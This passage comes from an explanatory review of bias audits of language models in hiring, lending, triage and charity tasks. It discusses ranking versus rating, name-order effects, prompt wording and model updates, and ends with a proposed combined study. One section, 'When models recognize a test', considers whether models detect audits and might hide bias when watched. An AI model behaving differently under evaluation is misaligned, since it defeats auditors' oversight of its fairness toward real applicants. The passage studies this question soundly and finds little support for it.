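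None of the 36 was statistically significant after correction. The main test, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was whether the Black–White gap in hiring changed between rating and ranking. It changed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points.

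The study doesn't rule out every effect that Lukk reported. The follow-up rankings excluded all but a very small penalty for Black applicants in hiring, but Lukk had found no ranking penalty for them. The clearest penalty he found was for Asian applicants, and the study's hiring estimate for that group was imprecise. The smallest penalties the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times the 0.067 that Lukk found for Asian applicants. The planted disparities described earlier showed the same limit in triage.

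Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, whereas earlier audits, by their account, forced models to put applicants in order. A model that must rank identical applications has to choose arbitrarily, which may explain part of Lukk's reversal. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's appeals to their own five models, both effects pointed in the same direction as before, but neither was statistically significant. The reversal could therefore be real for charity appeals and absent in hiring. The new study is good evidence that rating and ranking don't generally produce opposite biases, at least when models can report a tie.

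Different measures of the same ranking can disagree too. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, applied nine fairness measures to résumés with added cues to traits such as sex, age and disability. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the firm's limits for every cue. Two measures of the ranking itself gave borderline results, one of them for neutral résumés with no added cue. An auditor who tries many measures should expect some false alarms, so a borderline result on a single measure is weak evidence of bias.

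### List position and wording

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. In standardized terms, this was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. The difference between the two is uncertain, so position may not actually matter more. (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* attributes this rival effect to the choice between rating and ranking, but the researchers measured it in list position.)

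An advantage for the first name listed can look like racial bias. If an auditor always listed the White applicant first, a model with no racial bias would seem to favor White applicants by about a tenth of a position, which is more than the penalty Lukk found for Asian applicants. The 1977 housing study had the same weakness because testers of one race always went first. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided the problem by placing each group in each position equally often.

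They also tried two rewordings of the hiring instructions. The faulty name schedule described earlier made one rewording appear to create a large penalty for Black names. Under the original wording, the applications that carried Black names had already averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for those that carried White names. When the researchers reran the test with an equal share of names from each group on every application, one rewording increased the racial gap and the other reduced it, each by only about 0.01 points.

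Wording can still matter. Both rewordings asked for the same judgment in slightly different words. But when Keita and colleagues told models to estimate a salary "based on the name only," the gap between men and women widened in eight of ten combinations of model and role, even though the models still received the whole résumé. Because that instruction encourages models to use the name, the result is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it does in ordinary use.

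### When models recognize a test

Paired testing of people depends on secrecy, because someone who knows they are being tested may behave better than usual. Models can sometimes recognize a test too. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier test requests and asked what each was for. Without prompting, the models described 89% of the "transparent" requests, which listed one application four times under names suggesting different races, as tests of fairness or bias. They said this about only 2% of the "disguised" requests, in which the four applications also differed in quality, and about none of the requests with a single application.

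The models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes that included a test of fairness, the models chose that option for 70% of the disguised requests. But the models also chose it for 74% of similar requests in which all four names came from the same group, so there was no racial or sex difference to test. The list evidently suggested the answer, so the 2% figure is the better estimate of how often models recognize a disguised audit.

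In Lukk's study, a typical model divided the money equally every time when appeals differed only in the name. With disguised appeals, it did so in 2% of comparisons by race and 28% of comparisons by sex. The average racial gap was $36 when only the names differed and $121 when the appeals were disguised. Models might be hiding their bias when they notice a test, but Lukk points out that they could also be splitting the money equally because that is the right answer when appeals are otherwise identical.

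Vohra and Ravikiran's results support that innocent explanation. They also tested groups of applications that were identical except for a hobby or a neighborhood. The models tied all of these groups, just as they tied all the groups that differed only by race, so they tie otherwise identical applications whether or not race is involved. The models also called 89% of the hobby and neighborhood groups fairness tests. Because the models usually recognized a test exactly when the applications were otherwise identical, the study can't show whether recognition affected the answers.

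Lukk's larger dollar gap may also be partly due to chance. He averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences don't cancel out. If a model ignored race but its awards varied by about $700 from one disguised appeal to the next, the average gap would still be around $70 with 120 awards per race. In transparent requests, equal splitting removes both this random variation and any bias.

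Research on whether models recognize audits doesn't show that they discriminate when they don't recognize a test. In disguised rankings, which models rarely identified as tests, Vohra and Ravikiran found no racial gap that remained statistically significant after correction. When Karvonen and Marks made their prompts more realistic, the gaps that appeared favored Black applicants, the opposite of what a hidden bias against them would produce. But asking a model about a request afterward can't reveal whether it recognized the test while deciding, or whether that changed its answer.

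The findings show that a tie between identical applications is weak evidence of how a model will treat real applicants, who are never identical. In a human paired test, the testers visit the agent separately, so the agent is less likely to notice the test. Listing both names in one prompt with the same application can reveal the test to the model. An auditor can keep the test hidden by sending each application in its own session, or by assigning the names to applications that differ in other ways.

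### What a result shows after an update

Auditors often publish results for models that companies have already replaced. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 before Keita and colleagues could include it in their follow-up experiment on names and descriptive words. Companies also update models without changing the name customers use. Lukk therefore requested dated versions where he could and included three open models that anyone can download and test again. Yashwant and colleagues note that companies retrain their matching systems more often than auditors can build new sets of résumés by hand.

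An audit of an old version of a model is still evidence about decisions made with that version. If a landlord's chatbot turned Lopez away in March and was updated in June, an audit of the March version is still relevant to her case, but it is much weaker evidence about the June version. An auditor who found in 2023 that GPT-3.5-turbo favored White applicants would have been wrong to expect the same of GPT-4o-mini, which favored Black applicants. An audit that finds no discrimination can also go out of date.

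Changing a model's settings can change an audit's results. In the pain audit, turning on extended reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made it rate pain about a third of a point higher and offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. Differences between patients of different races mostly changed much less. In a small follow-up on two models, Vohra and Ravikiran found that reasoning reduced a slight advantage for Black names in hiring from 0.075 points to 0.009. An audit run with reasoning off may therefore misjudge a product that uses reasoning.

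If both versions of a model are still available, an auditor can measure the effect of an update by running the same prompts on each. If only the new version is available, the auditor can compare its results with those saved from the old version, as long as the settings and scoring are the same. The auditor should also include some new applications, in case the developer trained the new version on the published ones.

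### A study that could settle the main conflicts

The published audits differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show why their results disagree. A better study would give the same applications to every model and change one feature at a time. It might use ten models, including some older open ones, and four tasks: a yes-or-no decision, a rating, a ranking and a salary estimate. It would signal race and sex by name in one version of each prompt and by label in another, and run each version with and without a realistic description of the employer, for a total of 160 combinations.

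Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a gap of two percentage points in yes-or-no decisions takes about 2,160 independent pairs. Testing all 160 combinations with that many pairs each would take about 690,000 requests, less than half as many as Keita and colleagues planned for their study. Their 2,484 résumés would also supply enough base profiles. Researchers would need to balance the order of names in the rankings, allow ties in some rankings and forbid them in others, and include placebo pairs throughout.

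The most useful comparison would be between prompts with and without a description of the employer. Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps with such descriptions in models from 2025 or earlier, while Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no gaps with bare prompts in models from 2026. If the newer models also favor Black and female applicants when the prompt describes an employer, bare prompts miss a bias that could affect real hiring. If they don't, they have probably improved.

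Mortgage lending needs a separate test because no later audit has repeated Bowen and colleagues' study, which found the largest penalties for Black applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran included lending, but they used different models, twelve invented credit files instead of real loan data, and names instead of stated race. Researchers could give Bowen and colleagues' applications to both the old and new models, with the same labels and names. If only the old models penalize Black applicants, the models have changed. If both do, the twelve credit files or the bare prompts probably hid the problem.
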